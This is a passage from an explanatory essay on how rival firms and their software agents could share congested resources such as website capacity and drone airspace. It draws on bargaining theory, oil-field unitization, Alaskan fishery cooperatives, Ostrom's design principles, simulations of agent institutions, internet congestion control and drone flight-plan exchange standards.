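
Getting both sides to report honestly is expensive because each must receive the full gain that its honest report creates. The textbook chapter *18.2 Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem* shows that, in this example, the buyer and the seller must each receive 1/6 on average, while the trade creates only 1/6 in total. Under the VCG mechanism, the buyer would pay the seller's cost and the seller would receive the buyer's value, so an outsider would have to cover the difference.

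A firm can also sell restraint. One crawler operator might offer to pay another to send fewer requests in the busiest hour. Then c is the profit the second operator gives up, and v is the value to the first of avoiding the slowdown. The second exaggerates c and the first understates v. If both again run from 0 to 1, the overuse continues whenever the operators' combined gain from stopping it would be less than 1/4.

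The theorem has limits. If both firms know that a cut will cost at most 2 and be worth at least 3, a standing price of 2.5 works every time. According to the textbook chapter, the loss per trader also shrinks towards zero as the number of buyers and sellers grows, so a hundred drone companies trading identical slots should do much better than two. The chapter also notes that the result can fail when traders can divide the item into any quantity they like.

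Having many sellers doesn't help a buyer who needs all of them to agree, because the buyer can't replace one who holds out. Krier gives the example of a developer who needs the consent of every homeowner in a neighbourhood. He suggests that the owners form a club in which each privately enters the lowest payment they would accept, and software turns the entries into one offer at a common price. He argues that exaggerating would only risk losing the deal, but the common price has to satisfy the most reluctant owner, who can raise it by exaggerating. His other safeguard, a recurring tax on whatever value an owner claims, requires somebody with the power to tax.

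Figueroa (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, treats private information as a separate transaction cost. Cheaper lawyers and faster messages don't remove it, though contracts that reveal information only under agreed conditions might reduce it. Figueroa also notes that economists have done little work on negotiations that cover several issues and include payments. Agents bargaining over routes, times and quantities would be conducting negotiations of this kind.

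### Starting with shares

In the theorem's example, one company owns the whole slot, so both know from the start which is the seller. *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently* (1987), by Peter Cramton, Robert Gibbons and Paul Klemperer, offers a partial solution. It shows that if the parties own suitable shares instead, an efficient and voluntary procedure can exist without a subsidy.

Suppose the two drone companies each own half of the slot. Each submits a bid, and the higher bidder gets the whole slot and pays the other company half of its winning bid. In equilibrium, each company bids two-thirds of what the slot is worth to it. If the slot is worth 0.9 to one company and 0.3 to the other, they bid 0.6 and 0.2, and the winner pays 0.3. The winner ends up with 0.6, more than the 0.45 its half was worth to it. The loser gets 0.3 for a half that was worth 0.15 to it.

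The slot always goes to the company that values it more, so the two achieve the full average gain of 1/6. A loser whose value is close to the winner's can come out slightly behind. But when a company decides whether to take part, knowing only its own value, it expects to gain at least 1/24.

In ordinary bargaining, a seller wants to exaggerate what the slot is worth to it and a buyer wants to understate it. Shares help because a company that doesn't yet know whether it will buy or sell has less reason to lie in either direction. The shares don't have to be equal. In this example, an efficient procedure exists as long as the smaller share is at least 21 per cent.

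So the initial rights affect efficiency as well as fairness, whereas in Coase's frictionless world they don't affect efficiency. Equal tradable quotas would be a better starting point for two rival firms than giving everything to whichever arrived first. But Cramton and his co-authors assumed that the firms had already agreed on who owned what, which the firms in American oil fields couldn't do.

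### Oil fields

An oil reservoir often lies under land that many firms lease. The oil flows underground towards the wells that pump fastest, and under the American "rule of capture" it belongs to whoever brings it to the surface. Each firm therefore drills quickly to get its neighbours' oil before they get its own. This wastes both money on wells and oil. Underground pressure pushes oil to the surface, but hasty pumping lets the gas escape first, and the remaining oil thickens until much of it can no longer be recovered. At the Kelly-Snyder field in Texas, pressure fell by 46 per cent between 1947 and 1952.

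The firms can prevent this through unitization, a contract under which one of them operates the whole field and all of them share the net revenue. Libecap and Wiggins (1985), in *The Influence of Private Contractual Failure on Regulation*, cite trade-press estimates from the 1940s that early unitization could raise output two to five times in fields where dissolved gas drives the oil. They also describe the Slaughter field in west Texas, where the firms failed to agree on a single unit and formed 28 instead. To stop oil from crossing the boundaries between units, the firms drilled 427 injection wells that they did not need for production, at a total cost of about $156 million.

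By Coase's argument, firms with this much at stake should reach agreement, but in 1975 fieldwide units produced only 20 per cent of the oil in Texas. Wiggins and Libecap (1985) found in *Oil field unitization* that talks usually failed, mainly because of what each firm privately knew or believed about the value of its leases.

The firms had to fix their shares permanently when they signed, because once a single operator has closed some wells and turned others over to injection, nobody can tell whose lease a barrel came from. But each firm knew most about the rock around its own wells and had to guess at the rest. At the Prentice field, engineers' estimates of the rock's porosity differed by 60 to 100 per cent, which helped to delay agreement for nine years. Firms also distrusted their rivals' records, because any firm could misrepresent its own.

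A firm that thought the public estimate of its lease was too low had reason to wait until production proved it right, while one that thought the estimate too high wanted to sign at once. Paying the reluctant firms to join didn't solve the problem, because any firm could claim its lease was worth more than the estimate. Big firms with leases all over a field were less inclined to wait, since delay damaged their other leases. The most likely holdouts were small firms with one rich lease. Most private agreements came late in a field's life, when the firms had less to disagree about but could also prevent less waste.

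### Agreements made before drilling

The federal government encouraged firms to unitize before anyone had found oil. After someone identified a promising formation on federal land, the firms usually formed a unit within six months and divided costs and returns by acreage. As drilling showed where the oil was, only leases in the proven area received a share of the revenue, so a firm with a rich lease had less reason to fear subsidising a barren one. Oklahoma and Texas allowed units only on developed fields. Libecap and Wiggins compared the results:

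| Area | When firms could unitize | Whose consent they needed | Fieldwide units' share of output, 1948 | Share, 1975 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming (largely federal land) | Before exploration | A majority | 58% | 82% |
| Oklahoma | After development | 63% of operators, by acreage | 9% | 38% |
| Texas | After development | Everyone | 0% | 20% |

The table overstates the effect of timing. Antitrust law made unitization effectively illegal in Texas until 1949, and the three areas also had different voting rules. Federal leaseholders who joined a unit got longer leases and an exemption from a cap on their acreage. After adjusting for the size and depletion of the fields, Libecap and Wiggins estimated that Wyoming's share was still 59 percentage points higher than Texas's in 1975, but that difference reflects federal policy as a whole.

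Older federal fields, where firms had drilled before they negotiated, provide better evidence on timing. The exemption from the acreage cap applied there too, but negotiations were still long and often failed, much as in Texas. At Salt Creek, the largest field in Wyoming, unitization came 22 years after the discovery of oil.

The voting rule mattered as well. Oklahoma's share was on average 37 points above that of Texas after the same adjustments, though only 14 points above it in 1975. In 134 of the 261 Oklahoma fields that Libecap and Wiggins sampled, at least one operator hadn't agreed to the unit. Those units rested partly on state coercion, so they give only limited support to Coase's view. A frustrated majority also couldn't count on the state for help, because the firms that held out in private talks lobbied against laws that would have forced them to join. By 1985, according to Weaver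 (1986), every oil-producing state except Texas had passed a unitization law, though Texas had substantial unitization without one.

Fields that contain both oil and gas can also be hard to unitize. Smith and Libecap (2001), in *Regulatory Remedies to the Common Pool*, examine such fields, where voluntary unitization may fail to prevent the losses. Firms whose agents share several resources, such as landing pads and charging points, could similarly struggle to agree on the resources' relative value.

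### Bargaining in the laboratory

Field records can't show whether talks failed because firms were bluffing or because they honestly disagreed about what was fair. Wiggins, Hackett and Battalio therefore ran a bargaining experiment modelled on oil-field talks, reported in *Imperfect Information, Multilateral Bargaining, and Unitization* (1991). They concluded that imperfect information makes agreement less likely and changes the sharing rules people settle on. They also concluded that their results closely matched problems found earlier by the economist Alvin Roth and his colleagues.

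In Roth's experiments, pairs of players divided lottery tickets, and each player's tickets gave a chance at a different cash prize. When each player knew only their own prize, pairs tended to split the tickets equally. When both players knew both prizes, many favored giving more tickets to the player with the smaller prize, so that each could expect the same amount of money. What people knew affected what they thought was fair, so two oil firms with different data could each sincerely argue for a different formula, and even perfectly honest agents might have the same dispute.

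People also don't bargain as the equilibrium predicts when a game is new to them. *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading* (Crawford, 2015) draws on experiments in which most people think only a step or two ahead. In the sealed-price game, traders who assume the other side's price is random ask for too much. When two of them meet, their average gain is well below 9/64. Traders who think one step further ask for less and gain more than 9/64.

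If nobody can predict how the traders will reason, Crawford recommends a fixed price that each side can only accept or refuse. In the slot example, a price of 1/2 leads to a trade when v is above 1/2 and c is below it. The average gain is 1/8, three-quarters of the maximum, and neither side can do better by lying. Rival firms setting up a market for their agents might reasonably accept that small loss in return for a system that works on the first day.

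### The Chignik salmon cooperative

In Chignik, Alaska, salmon fishers made a contract without everyone's consent. The state had limited the fishery to about 100 permits and closed the season once the catch reached its target. This protected the fish, but the boats still raced one another for shares of the catch. Deacon, Parker and Costello (2010), in *Overcoming the common pool problem through voluntary cooperation*, explain why the race was costly. Sockeye salmon swim towards the port, so they are cheapest to catch close to it, but a boat that goes further out reaches them first. When every boat does this, the fleet spends more to catch the same number of fish.

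In 2002 the regulators let permit holders form a cooperative and gave it part of the allowed catch. Anyone who preferred to fish alone could compete for the rest under the old rules, during separate openings. The cooperative worked much like a single firm that shared its profits. It concentrated the fishing among its more skilled members while the others stayed ashore. It also decided where and when the boats would fish, passed on information about where the salmon were, and provided shared equipment. Deacon and colleagues found no sign that the independents did any of this.

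They estimated that the fishery's rent, the surplus after costs, rose by at least 25 per cent. The evidence is stronger than in most studies of this kind, because the two groups fished the same run of salmon at different times and the rules changed twice, in opposite directions. The second change came in early 2005, when an Alaska Supreme Court decision in a suit by two independents shut the cooperative down and restored the old system.

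Deacon and colleagues' model predicts this kind of opposition. People who are good at racing do well under the old rules, and they lose if the regulator gives the cooperative too much of the catch. The economists argue that nobody has to lose if the regulator divides the catch well. The outcome still wouldn't be fully efficient, because the independents would keep racing one another.

The oil firms had to agree on a share for every lease. At Chignik, the regulator only had to divide the catch between the cooperative and the fishers outside it, and anyone who disliked the cooperative's terms could stay out. A website could try something similar by giving a group of crawler operators a joint allowance and leaving everyone else under the existing limits. The members could then download each page once and share the copy. The site would need to keep the two groups' traffic apart, as the Chignik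 regulator kept the two groups of fishers apart by opening the fishery to them at different times.

### Signing early

*Contracting and the Commons*, a Center for Growth and Opportunity chapter comparing Libecap's work with Ostrom's, says that users will agree to a contract only if each expects to do at least as well with it as without it. This condition is much easier to meet before the users learn who would do best without a contract. Fishers at Chignik already knew how good they were at racing when the cooperative began, whereas the firms in a federal exploration unit didn't yet know which of them had the oil.

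There is also a mathematical case for contracts signed before firms learn their own values. The Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem applies to firms that can still refuse after learning them. Firms that commit beforehand can use the 1979 scheme of Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet, which Harrison and Lagunoff adapted for countries. Under this scheme, every worthwhile trade goes ahead without outside money. In the slot example, each company expects to gain 1/12 when it signs. But a buyer that then discovers the slot is worth almost nothing to it expects to lose 1/12, and will leave if it can. An early contract therefore has to bind the firms after they learn their values, which requires a court or money already in escrow.

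Drone companies could agree on how to divide a new corridor before it opens, while none of them has any record of demand there. It is probably too late for crawler operators to do this with Wikipedia, because the heavy users already know who they are. The operators might still agree in advance on who will cut back during an outage, if nobody can predict whose traffic will be most urgent. Agents that update their forecasts every few seconds leave little time for such agreements, so the firms would have to sign for next month's slots before their agents could usefully forecast demand for that month.

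Firms that sign early also know less about what the contract should contain. The federal oil units handled this by fixing a formula that gave firms a share for each acre in the proven area, then enlarging or shrinking that area as drilling revealed more. Acreage was a good basis because no firm could increase it by pumping faster. If crawler operators based their shares on past requests instead, the largest share would go to whoever had used the servers most, and any operator that expected a contract would have a reason to send more requests before it was signed.

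## The case for rules made and policed by the users

Elinor Ostrom studied communities that set their own limits on shared pastures, forests and irrigation canals. She found lasting examples in Switzerland, Spain, Japan and the United States, as well as failures. She concluded that users who can talk to one another, see what the others take and change their own rules often sustain a resource without a central owner or full privatisation.

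Such users often deal with private information by tying each person's share to something the neighbours can see, so they don't need a VCG auction. In 1517 the Swiss village of Törbel ruled that nobody could send more cows to the summer pasture than he could feed through the winter. Faking a barn full of hay was harder than exaggerating how much grazing he needed. The rule probably didn't produce the efficient allocation, but Ostrom judged arrangements mainly by whether they lasted, which is an easier test to pass than efficiency.

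### Eight design principles

In 1990 Ostrom listed eight features that the lasting arrangements tended to share. She called them design principles, and each deals with a problem of information or incentives.

1. The resource and the group entitled to use it have clear boundaries. Otherwise, users who hold back only leave more for outsiders.
2. The rules suit local conditions. Törbel's rule worked where everyone had to store winter fodder, which a distant official might not have known.
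3. Most people affected by the rules can help change them. They are usually the first to notice when a rule stops working. Baur and Nax (2021), in *Measures against the abandonment of common property summer pastures*, note that such pastures once needed protection from overuse and now suffer from underuse.
4. The monitors are users or answer to them. Everyone benefits from monitoring but would rather leave the work to somebody else, so it helps if people do it in passing. Where farmers take turns with canal water, the next in line has every reason to check that the last one stops on time.
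5. Penalties start small and grow with repeated offences. A small first penalty tells an offender that somebody is watching, without driving out a person who made an honest mistake.
6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply. Two honest people may read the same rule differently, and a grievance that drags on gives both a reason to stop complying.
7. Governments respect the users' right to make rules. If they don't, anyone who loses a local argument can ask officials or judges to overturn the result, as two independent fishers did at Chignik.
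8. In large systems, small groups operate within bigger ones. Farmers on one branch of a canal can watch each other, but only a wider body can divide the water between branches.

In 2010 Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor Tomás reviewed 91 studies relevant to these principles. Pitt and Diaconescu, in *The Algorithmic Governance of Common-Pool Resources*, describe the review as confirming the principles with only minor adjustments. The main adjustment was to split three principles in two, for example by separating monitoring of users from monitoring of the resource.

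This support is only a correlation, since nobody assigned the rules to communities at random. In 2001, Arun Agrawal counted more than 30 factors that might affect whether such arrangements last, and field studies can't easily separate them all. Ostrom (2002) listed group size and differences among members as theoretical puzzles. Both matter for rival firms, which may be numerous and have very different needs.

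### Talking and fining in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments can change one rule at a time. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, tested whether people can keep agreements that no outsider enforces. Eight people each received tokens to divide between a private account, which paid 5 cents per token, and a shared pool, which paid less per token as the total in it rose. With X tokens in the pool, the group earned

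X(18 − X/4)

cents more than it would have earned from the private accounts alone. This has the same form as the earlier X(12 − X). The group's gain is largest at 36 tokens. In equilibrium each person puts in 8, or 64 in all, and the group gets only 40 per cent of the largest gain.

Some groups could hold a discussion, after which everyone made their choices in private. In others, people could pay a small fee to fine another player, and some groups could do both. These were the average results when each person had 25 tokens:

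| What the group could do | Share of the largest possible gain | After fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine | 21% | 21% |
| Talk once | 55% | 55% |
| Talk repeatedly | 73% | 73% |
| Fine, but not talk | 37% | 9% |
| Talk once, with fines imposed by the experimenters | 85% | 67% |
| Talk once, with fines the group chose to have | 93% | 90% |

When people couldn't talk to each other, they did worse than the equilibrium predicts. Discussion helped a great deal, even though anyone could break a promise without consequence. Fines without discussion improved people's choices, but cost more than the improvement was worth. Groups that had discussed a plan and chosen to have fines rarely needed to use them. Those groups may have been more cooperative to begin with, so the difference between their results and those of groups with imposed fines may not be due to choice alone.

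Everyone in these experiments had the same number of tokens and the same payoffs, so an equal split was an obvious agreement. Firms with private needs would first have to agree on whose need was greater.

### Ostrom's principles as a program

*Axiomatisation of Socio-Economic Principles for Self-Organising Institutions* (Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis, 2012) turned the first six principles into rules for software agents. It didn't test the last two because its simulation had no government that could interfere and only one level of organisation.

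The rules use a formal logic that tracks how each event changes an agent's rights and duties. Any agent can physically take units from the pool, but a request counts only if the agent is a member, hasn't already asked in that round and isn't serving a penalty.

In the simulation, 100 members and 20 outsiders have access to a pool that holds up to 10,000 units. A round goes as follows:

1. The members vote on how to share the pool. A queue gives agents whatever they ask for, in order, for as long as the pool lasts. A ration limits each agent to an equal share. Agents generally vote for the queue when the pool is more than three-quarters full and for the ration otherwise, and the option with the most votes wins.
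2. Members state how much they want. Under the queue this averages 50 units, and they ask in nine rounds out of ten. An agent called the head then makes the allocations.
3. The agents take their units, and some take more than their allocation.
4. A monitor checks a sample of agents and reports offenders to the head.
5. The pool refills at a rate that changes every 50 rounds.

Under the queue, members ask for about 4,500 units a round in total. In bad periods the pool regains at most 3,500, so it runs out unless members switch to the ration.

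A member cannot request anything for five rounds after a first offence, ten after a second and fifteen after a third. A fourth offence expels it permanently. A member can appeal, and the head cancels the penalty if nobody has reported that member in the previous 30 rounds.

The agents report their own needs, and the rules include no check on those reports. Cheating here means taking up to 20 per cent more than the allocation. An agent could gain by exaggerating its needs under the queue, but under the ration it can't get more than the equal share, whatever it claims. The ration therefore has the same strength and weakness as Harrison and Lagunoff's quota that ignores reports.

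Pitt and colleagues ran each set of rules 100 times. When all members were honest and half the outsiders stole, every pool with only a guarded boundary was empty after about 140 rounds. Adding the allocation rules made a fifth of the pools last more than twice as long. When the members could also vote, all 100 pools lasted to the end. Much of this benefit may have come from speed. The members voted every round, while the outside official they replaced followed the same reasoning but reviewed the method only every 50 rounds.

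In a harder test, half the members took too much and some made honest mistakes:

| Rules in force | Pools that ran dry | Total use, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary, allocation and voting | Most before round 140, the rest soon after round 300 | 38% |
| The same, plus monitoring and exclusion for a first offence | Very few | 50% |
| The same, but with graduated penalties | None | 77% |
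| The same, plus appeals | Very few | 79% |

Excluding members for a first offence saved most pools but removed far more than half of the 100 members, many of them for mistakes. Graduated penalties kept more members in, and allowing appeals kept still more. With appeals, however, the head sometimes cleared deliberate cheats, and a few pools ran dry early.

Monitoring can also do harm, because checking one member takes 50 units from the pool. When all the members were honest, ten checks a round emptied every pool before round 150 and cut total use from 99 to 20 per cent of the maximum. When half of them cheated but nobody made mistakes, ten checks a round raised total use from 30 to 65 per cent, while one check a round raised it only to 37 per cent.

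The size of the penalties helps to explain why one check a round was too few. Under the queue, an agent that cheats gains at most about 9 extra units a round. With ten checks a round, it gains about 90 units between reports, and its first penalty amounts to about 225 units in lost requests. With one check, it gains about 900 units before receiving the same penalty.

The simulated agents don't make this calculation. The programmers set how far each one complies, though an agent that has served a penalty may choose to comply more. None looks for loopholes, and the monitor never makes a mistake. Pitt and colleagues concluded that the principles are "necessary and sufficient" for lasting electronic institutions, which is too strong a claim to rest on agents like these. They did establish that the principles are precise enough for a computer to run and that the right amount of monitoring depends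 on how many members cheat.

Pitt has since worked on fairer ways to allocate the pool. In *Distributive Justice*, a set of course slides, Pitt and Mertzani (2024) describe a game in which nobody can inspect an agent's true needs. The program ranks agents on several observable measures, such as how little they have received, how much they have contributed and how often they have complied. The agents vote on how much weight each ranking gets. One ranking favours agents that have asked for less on average, so an agent that habitually exaggerates its needs loses some priority. Of the methods tested, only this one kept the system going while benefiting the agents that complied. Allocations were often very unequal in single rounds but mostly evened out over time.

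### The Bering Sea pollock fleet

The companies that catch pollock in the Bering Sea are commercial rivals, so they resemble the owners of competing agents more closely than Ostrom's villagers do. In the early 1990s they had too many boats and processing plants. The American Fisheries Act of 1998 named the vessels and processors that could take part and divided the catch among sectors, such as boats that deliver to shore and catcher-processors, which process their own fish. It also funded the buyout of nine of the 29 active catcher-processors.

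The firms then formed cooperatives, which divided each sector's share among their members by private contract. Bibb, of the National Marine Fisheries Service, explains in *Bering Sea Pollock Cooperatives under the American Fisheries Act* that the cooperatives enforce these contracts and arrange transfers between members. The Service doesn't manage the individual shares, but it can close a sector that keeps fishing after using up its allocation. The fleet became more efficient and shifted towards more valuable products, according to *Comprehensive incentives for reducing Chinook salmon bycatch in the Bering Sea* (Sugihara, Criddle and colleagues, 2018).

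These shares covered only pollock, but the nets also caught salmon. When the fleet's salmon catch, or bycatch, rose too high, regulators closed fixed areas. A boat that found plenty of pollock among salmon could keep the profit, while any closure applied to the whole fleet. The closures also worked badly because boats that had to leave the closed areas often found more salmon outside them.

*Rolling Hot Spot Closure Areas in the Bering Sea Walleye Pollock Fishery*, by Haflinger and Gruver, describes the system that the companies designed instead. Observers on the boats recorded the catch and sent the data almost immediately to a private company, Sea State. Sea State briefly closed areas with high salmon bycatch, moving the closures as the salmon moved. All the cooperatives signed a contract that required their boats to stay out of the closed areas, with substantial penalties for violations,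 and satellite records showed whether the boats complied.

This arrangement got useful information from competitors without relying on their honesty. A captain who has found a good fishing ground has little reason to report that it is full of salmon. Under the contract, the observer reported the catch, and neither the captain nor a rival decided which areas to close.

Regulators let the fleet use the system instead of the fixed closures from June to November 2006. Haflinger and Gruver estimated that, among boats that had to leave a closed area, bycatch of Chinook salmon was 20 per cent lower than it would have been without the system, and bycatch of other salmon, mostly chum, was 64 per cent lower. These figures don't cover the whole fleet, and they depend on a prediction of what the boats would otherwise have caught. Haflinger also worked for Sea State.

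In 2007 the fleet caught a record 109,100 Chinook. The rolling closures moved boats away from the worst places but did not limit the total catch. The regional fishery council responded with rules, in effect from 2011, that combined a cap with private contracts. Firms that sign an approved contract fish under an overall cap of 60,000 Chinook. The contract must reward boats for avoiding salmon or penalise them for failing to, even when the fleet is far below the cap. A sector that exceeds its part of a lower target of 47,591 in three out of seven years permanently loses access to the higher cap. Boats that refuse to sign compete for a share of a cap of 28,496.

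Sugihara and colleagues report that Chinook bycatch has since been 59 per cent lower than in 1991–2010. But nobody had estimates of how many Chinook were in those waters, so a smaller salmon population could explain some of the fall. Sugihara had earlier designed a different plan for the fleet, with tradable credits for each boat, and the paper criticises the current system for not strengthening its incentives when salmon are scarce.

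### When the limit gets close

Voluntary cooperation also seems to be weakest when the resource is scarce. In *Common property, information, and cooperation*, Haynie, Hicks and Schnier (2009) studied where boats chose to fish in another Alaskan fishery, this one for flatfish. All the boats received information about bycatch, and keeping bycatch low prolonged the season for everyone. Many boats cooperated conditionally, but cooperation weakened as the bycatch limit tightened.

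A fishing boat that expects the season to end soon has less to gain from holding back. Similarly, a crawler operator that believes a website will cut everyone off within the hour has reason to speed up, because slowing down would save capacity it may never get to use. A limit for each user avoids this race but causes a different problem when bad luck largely determines who exceeds it.

Boats in the Pacific whiting fishery, off Washington, Oregon and California, rarely catch protected rockfish, but one unlucky haul can use up a boat's whole allowance. *Bycatch Quotas, Risk Pools, and Cooperation in the Pacific Whiting Fishery* describes how fishers insure each other by combining their allowances in "risk pools". As with other insurance, members may become careless, and those with the riskiest boats have the most reason to join.

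Since 2011 the boats that deliver to motherships, which process the catch at sea, have belonged to a single cooperative. It closes nine areas all year, restricts fishing at night and shares catch data daily through Sea State. The boats serving a mothership have to move if their three-day average bycatch rate exceeds 125 per cent of a base rate. The cooperative also divides the season into as many as four pools, so that unlucky hauls early on can't use up the whole year's bycatch allowance. In most years at least one pool reached its limit and had to stop fishing.

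Boats that deliver to shore don't have to join a pool, so their pool uses terms much like an insurer's. For most rockfish species, a member keeps half its allowance and puts the other half into a common reserve. After using its own half, it can draw on the reserve only if its bycatch rate is below 120 per cent of the base rate. Otherwise it has to stop fishing for a week or contribute more quota.

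The risk pools kept bycatch within the overall limits and spared individual boats from having to stop because of bad luck. But bycatch rates did not clearly fall after 2011, and rockfish bycatch by the boats delivering to shore rose as the stocks recovered and their quotas grew. The mothership cooperative reported no violations, but outsiders can't check this because it doesn't publish the boundaries of its closed areas. The pools therefore offer better evidence for sharing risk than for reducing use. Crawler operators could use a similar reserve for unexpected bursts of traffic, with a higher price or a pause for anyone who drew on it too often.

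### Agents that can be copied and renamed

An excluded software agent can come back under a new name within minutes, whereas a fishing boat is expensive and easy to recognise when it returns to port. The agents in Pitt and colleagues' simulation couldn't come back, because each had a fixed name and exclusion was permanent. If an agent could rejoin after one round, it would lose about 45 units per report instead of 225. That is less than the 90 it gains between reports, so it would benefit from cheating even with ten checks a round.

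A firm can defeat the rules without breaking them by registering copies of its agent. Suppose 100 firms have one agent each and share 4,000 units equally, so each gets 40. If one firm registers ten agents, the units are split 109 ways and that firm gets about 367. It also gets ten votes on the next rule. If a software error then makes all ten agents take too much at once, each receives the lenient penalty for a first offence.

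The obvious remedy is to make the firms the members. Each firm would have one allocation, one vote and one record of offences, however many agents it ran. The group would need to trace every agent reliably to its owner, or at least require a deposit that newcomers forfeit if they cheat. In the example, any deposit worth more than 45 units would make cheating and rejoining unprofitable. Because firms differ in size, they might prefer votes weighted by their shares, but the largest could then write rules that suit themselves.

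Several of the principles may be easier to follow in software. Agents can apply a new rule in the next round, and a server can easily record every request. A program can settle routine appeals and leave the difficult ones to people. But unlike a farmer, who can see his neighbour's canal gate, a crawler can't see what other crawlers take. The website or a third party like Sea State would have to measure each firm's use and report any violations to the others.

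Graduated penalties need a faster first step, because an agent can send thousands of requests before anyone at its firm reads a warning. The server could slow the agent down automatically, and the firms could decide later whether to penalize its owner. Discussion may be harder to carry over to LLM agents, because the people in the 1992 experiments largely kept promises they were free to break, and agents may not.

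Limiting who can use a resource is hardest on the open internet. The pollock companies could reach an agreement because a federal law kept other boats out. The crawler operators that identify themselves to Wikimedia could form a similar group, but anonymous crawlers could use the capacity its members saved. In laboratory experiments, outsiders change how much they take when a group cuts back, and the group's members break their agreements more often when they can blame outsiders for the overuse.

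## The case for protocols that exchange plans instead of private data

To keep their drones from colliding, two companies only need to know where each other's drones will be and when. Neither has to reveal what its drone carries or what the customer paid. Many engineers think rival agents can do most of their coordinating this way. Each agent announces what it intends to do, or how it would respond to a change, without giving its reasons. The agents then arrive at compatible plans by following a protocol, which is an agreed set of messages and rules for responding to them.

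Firms have less to do under this approach than under the other three. They don't have to value each slot, as bidders in the airspace auction did, or negotiate a price, or meet to write rules. Their agents can also exchange plans in a fraction of a second. Engineers built such protocols long before LLM agents existed, and two early designs show what the protocols can do and what assumptions they depend on.

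### The contract net

The computer scientist Reid Smith published the contract net in 1980 as a way for connected computers to share out work without a central scheduler. Any computer with a task to hand over becomes the manager of that task and goes through three steps:

1. Announce. The manager describes the task, states which computers are eligible and what a bid should contain, and sets a deadline.
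2. Bid. Each eligible computer weighs the task against its other work and, if the task suits it, replies with what it can offer.
3. Award. The manager picks the best bid and notifies the winner, which does the work and reports the result. The winner can also split the task and announce the parts in the same way.

Suppose a delivery company has a parcel for a street that two rivals' drones will pass this afternoon. Its agent announces the parcel's size, destination and deadline. One rival bids a detour of four minutes and the other bids nine, so the company gives the parcel to the first. The corridor then carries two flights instead of three, and neither rival has to reveal its route.

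The contract net specifies the order of messages but doesn't give agents a reason to bid honestly. Smith's computers didn't need one because they were all working on the same problem. A rival delivery company, however, might bid four minutes to win the parcel and then take twenty. Once the bids include prices, the award is an auction, and the manager needs payment rules that make honest bids worthwhile.

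### Congestion control on the internet

Computers send data over the internet in small packets. A router that receives packets faster than it can forward them has to drop some. In October 1986, congestion of this kind cut the data rate between two sites in Berkeley, about 400 yards apart, from 32,000 bits per second to 40. Computers re-sent packets that seemed to be lost, often while the originals were still in a queue, and the copies made the queues longer.

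Van Jacobson and Michael Karels, who worked at the two sites, responded with new rules for senders. A sender raises its rate by a small fixed amount as long as its packets arrive. When a packet goes missing, the sender treats the loss as a sign of congestion and halves its rate.

Suppose two senders share a link that can carry 100 packets a second. One is sending 80 and the other 20, so the link is full and both start to lose packets:

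| Moment | First sender | Second sender | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link full | 80 | 20 | 60 |
| After the first cut | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| Link full again | 65 | 35 | 30 |
| After the second cut | 32.5 | 17.5 | 15 |
| Link full again | 57.5 | 42.5 | 15 |
| After the third cut | 28.75 | 21.25 | 7.5 |

Each cut halves the gap because the faster sender cuts more, and the gap stays the same while both add equal amounts, so the rates converge. If the senders cut by equal amounts, the gap would remain at 60. If they raised their rates by equal percentages, the first would always send four times as much as the second. In practice, senders with a longer round trip to the receiver raise their rates more slowly, so real shares are less equal than in the table.

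Neither sender tells the other anything, and no authority needs to know how many senders there are. But the senders end up with equal shares, whatever each one's data is worth. This has the same drawback as equal quotas when one firm needs the resource more.

The rules also work only if senders obey them. Suppose both are sending 50 and the first stops cutting its rate. The second halves its rate to 25, then both add 12.5, reaching 62.5 and 37.5. The second sender loses another quarter of its rate in every cycle, and after ten cycles it has less than 3 of the 100. If everyone ignored the cuts, the collapse would return. A sender can also obey the rules and gain by opening more connections, because the rules equalise rates between connections, not between firms. With nine connections to a rival's one, it would get about 90 per cent of the link.

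Congestion control spread because it came built into operating systems, and most people had no reason to change it. Competing firms write their own agents and do have a reason to leave out similar limits. A crawler could slow down whenever a website did, but the capacity it gave up would go to crawlers that kept their speed.

### How rival drones share the sky

Drone companies have taken plan exchange between competitors further than most. Operators of small, low-altitude drones rely on service suppliers instead of human controllers. A supplier may be the operator's own software or a company it hires, and the suppliers coordinate with one another. In the United States, they use ASTM International's F3548-21 standard.

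A supplier describes each flight as an operational intent, a chain of four-dimensional volumes. Each volume is a block of airspace with a start time and an end time. Before a flight, the supplier proceeds as follows:

1. It asks a shared directory which other suppliers have flights planned nearby at about the same time. The directory lists who manages each flight but doesn't hold the detailed plans.
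2. It requests the operational intents from those suppliers.
3. It checks whether any block in its own plan overlaps one of theirs in both space and time.
4. If it finds an overlap, it changes the route, altitude or departure time and checks again.
5. It registers its plan with the directory, which accepts the plan only if the supplier has seen the latest version of every other plan nearby.
6. It sends the plan to any supplier that has asked for news about that area.

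Without the fifth step, two suppliers planning at the same moment could both find a block empty and both take it.

Suppose one company has reserved a block of airspace above a road junction from 14:02 to 14:04, and a rival's drone would cross it at 14:03. The rival can leave two minutes later, go around the block or fly above it. The rival doesn't learn what the first drone is carrying, and the first company doesn't have to do anything.

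Exchanging plans still reveals some private information, because a company that collects its rival's operational intents can work out which neighbourhoods order most and when. Sachs, Evans and colleagues point out in *Evaluating Fairness in UTM Architecture and Operations* (2020), a report for Airbus, that an operator may learn more by reserving bigger blocks than it needs, because it then has to negotiate with more competitors. Cryptography might let suppliers check for overlaps without showing each other their plans, but the standard relies on suppliers exchanging them.

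Safety depends on how many operators take part, because a supplier can't plan around a flight that nobody has registered. If drones meet at random, both are in the system in only 81 per cent of meetings when 90 per cent of drones take part, and in 25 per cent when half do. In all other meetings, the drones have to detect and avoid each other in the air.

Competitors might also see an overlap and both refuse to move. Sachs and colleagues considered requiring suppliers only to detect conflicts and trusting them to negotiate a solution. They expected this to fail on busy routes at busy times, when a delay costs the company that accepts it. Some government bodies have suggested an "honest broker" to settle all conflicts, but a failure in the broker's system would affect every drone in the area.

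### Wing and Flytrex in Dallas

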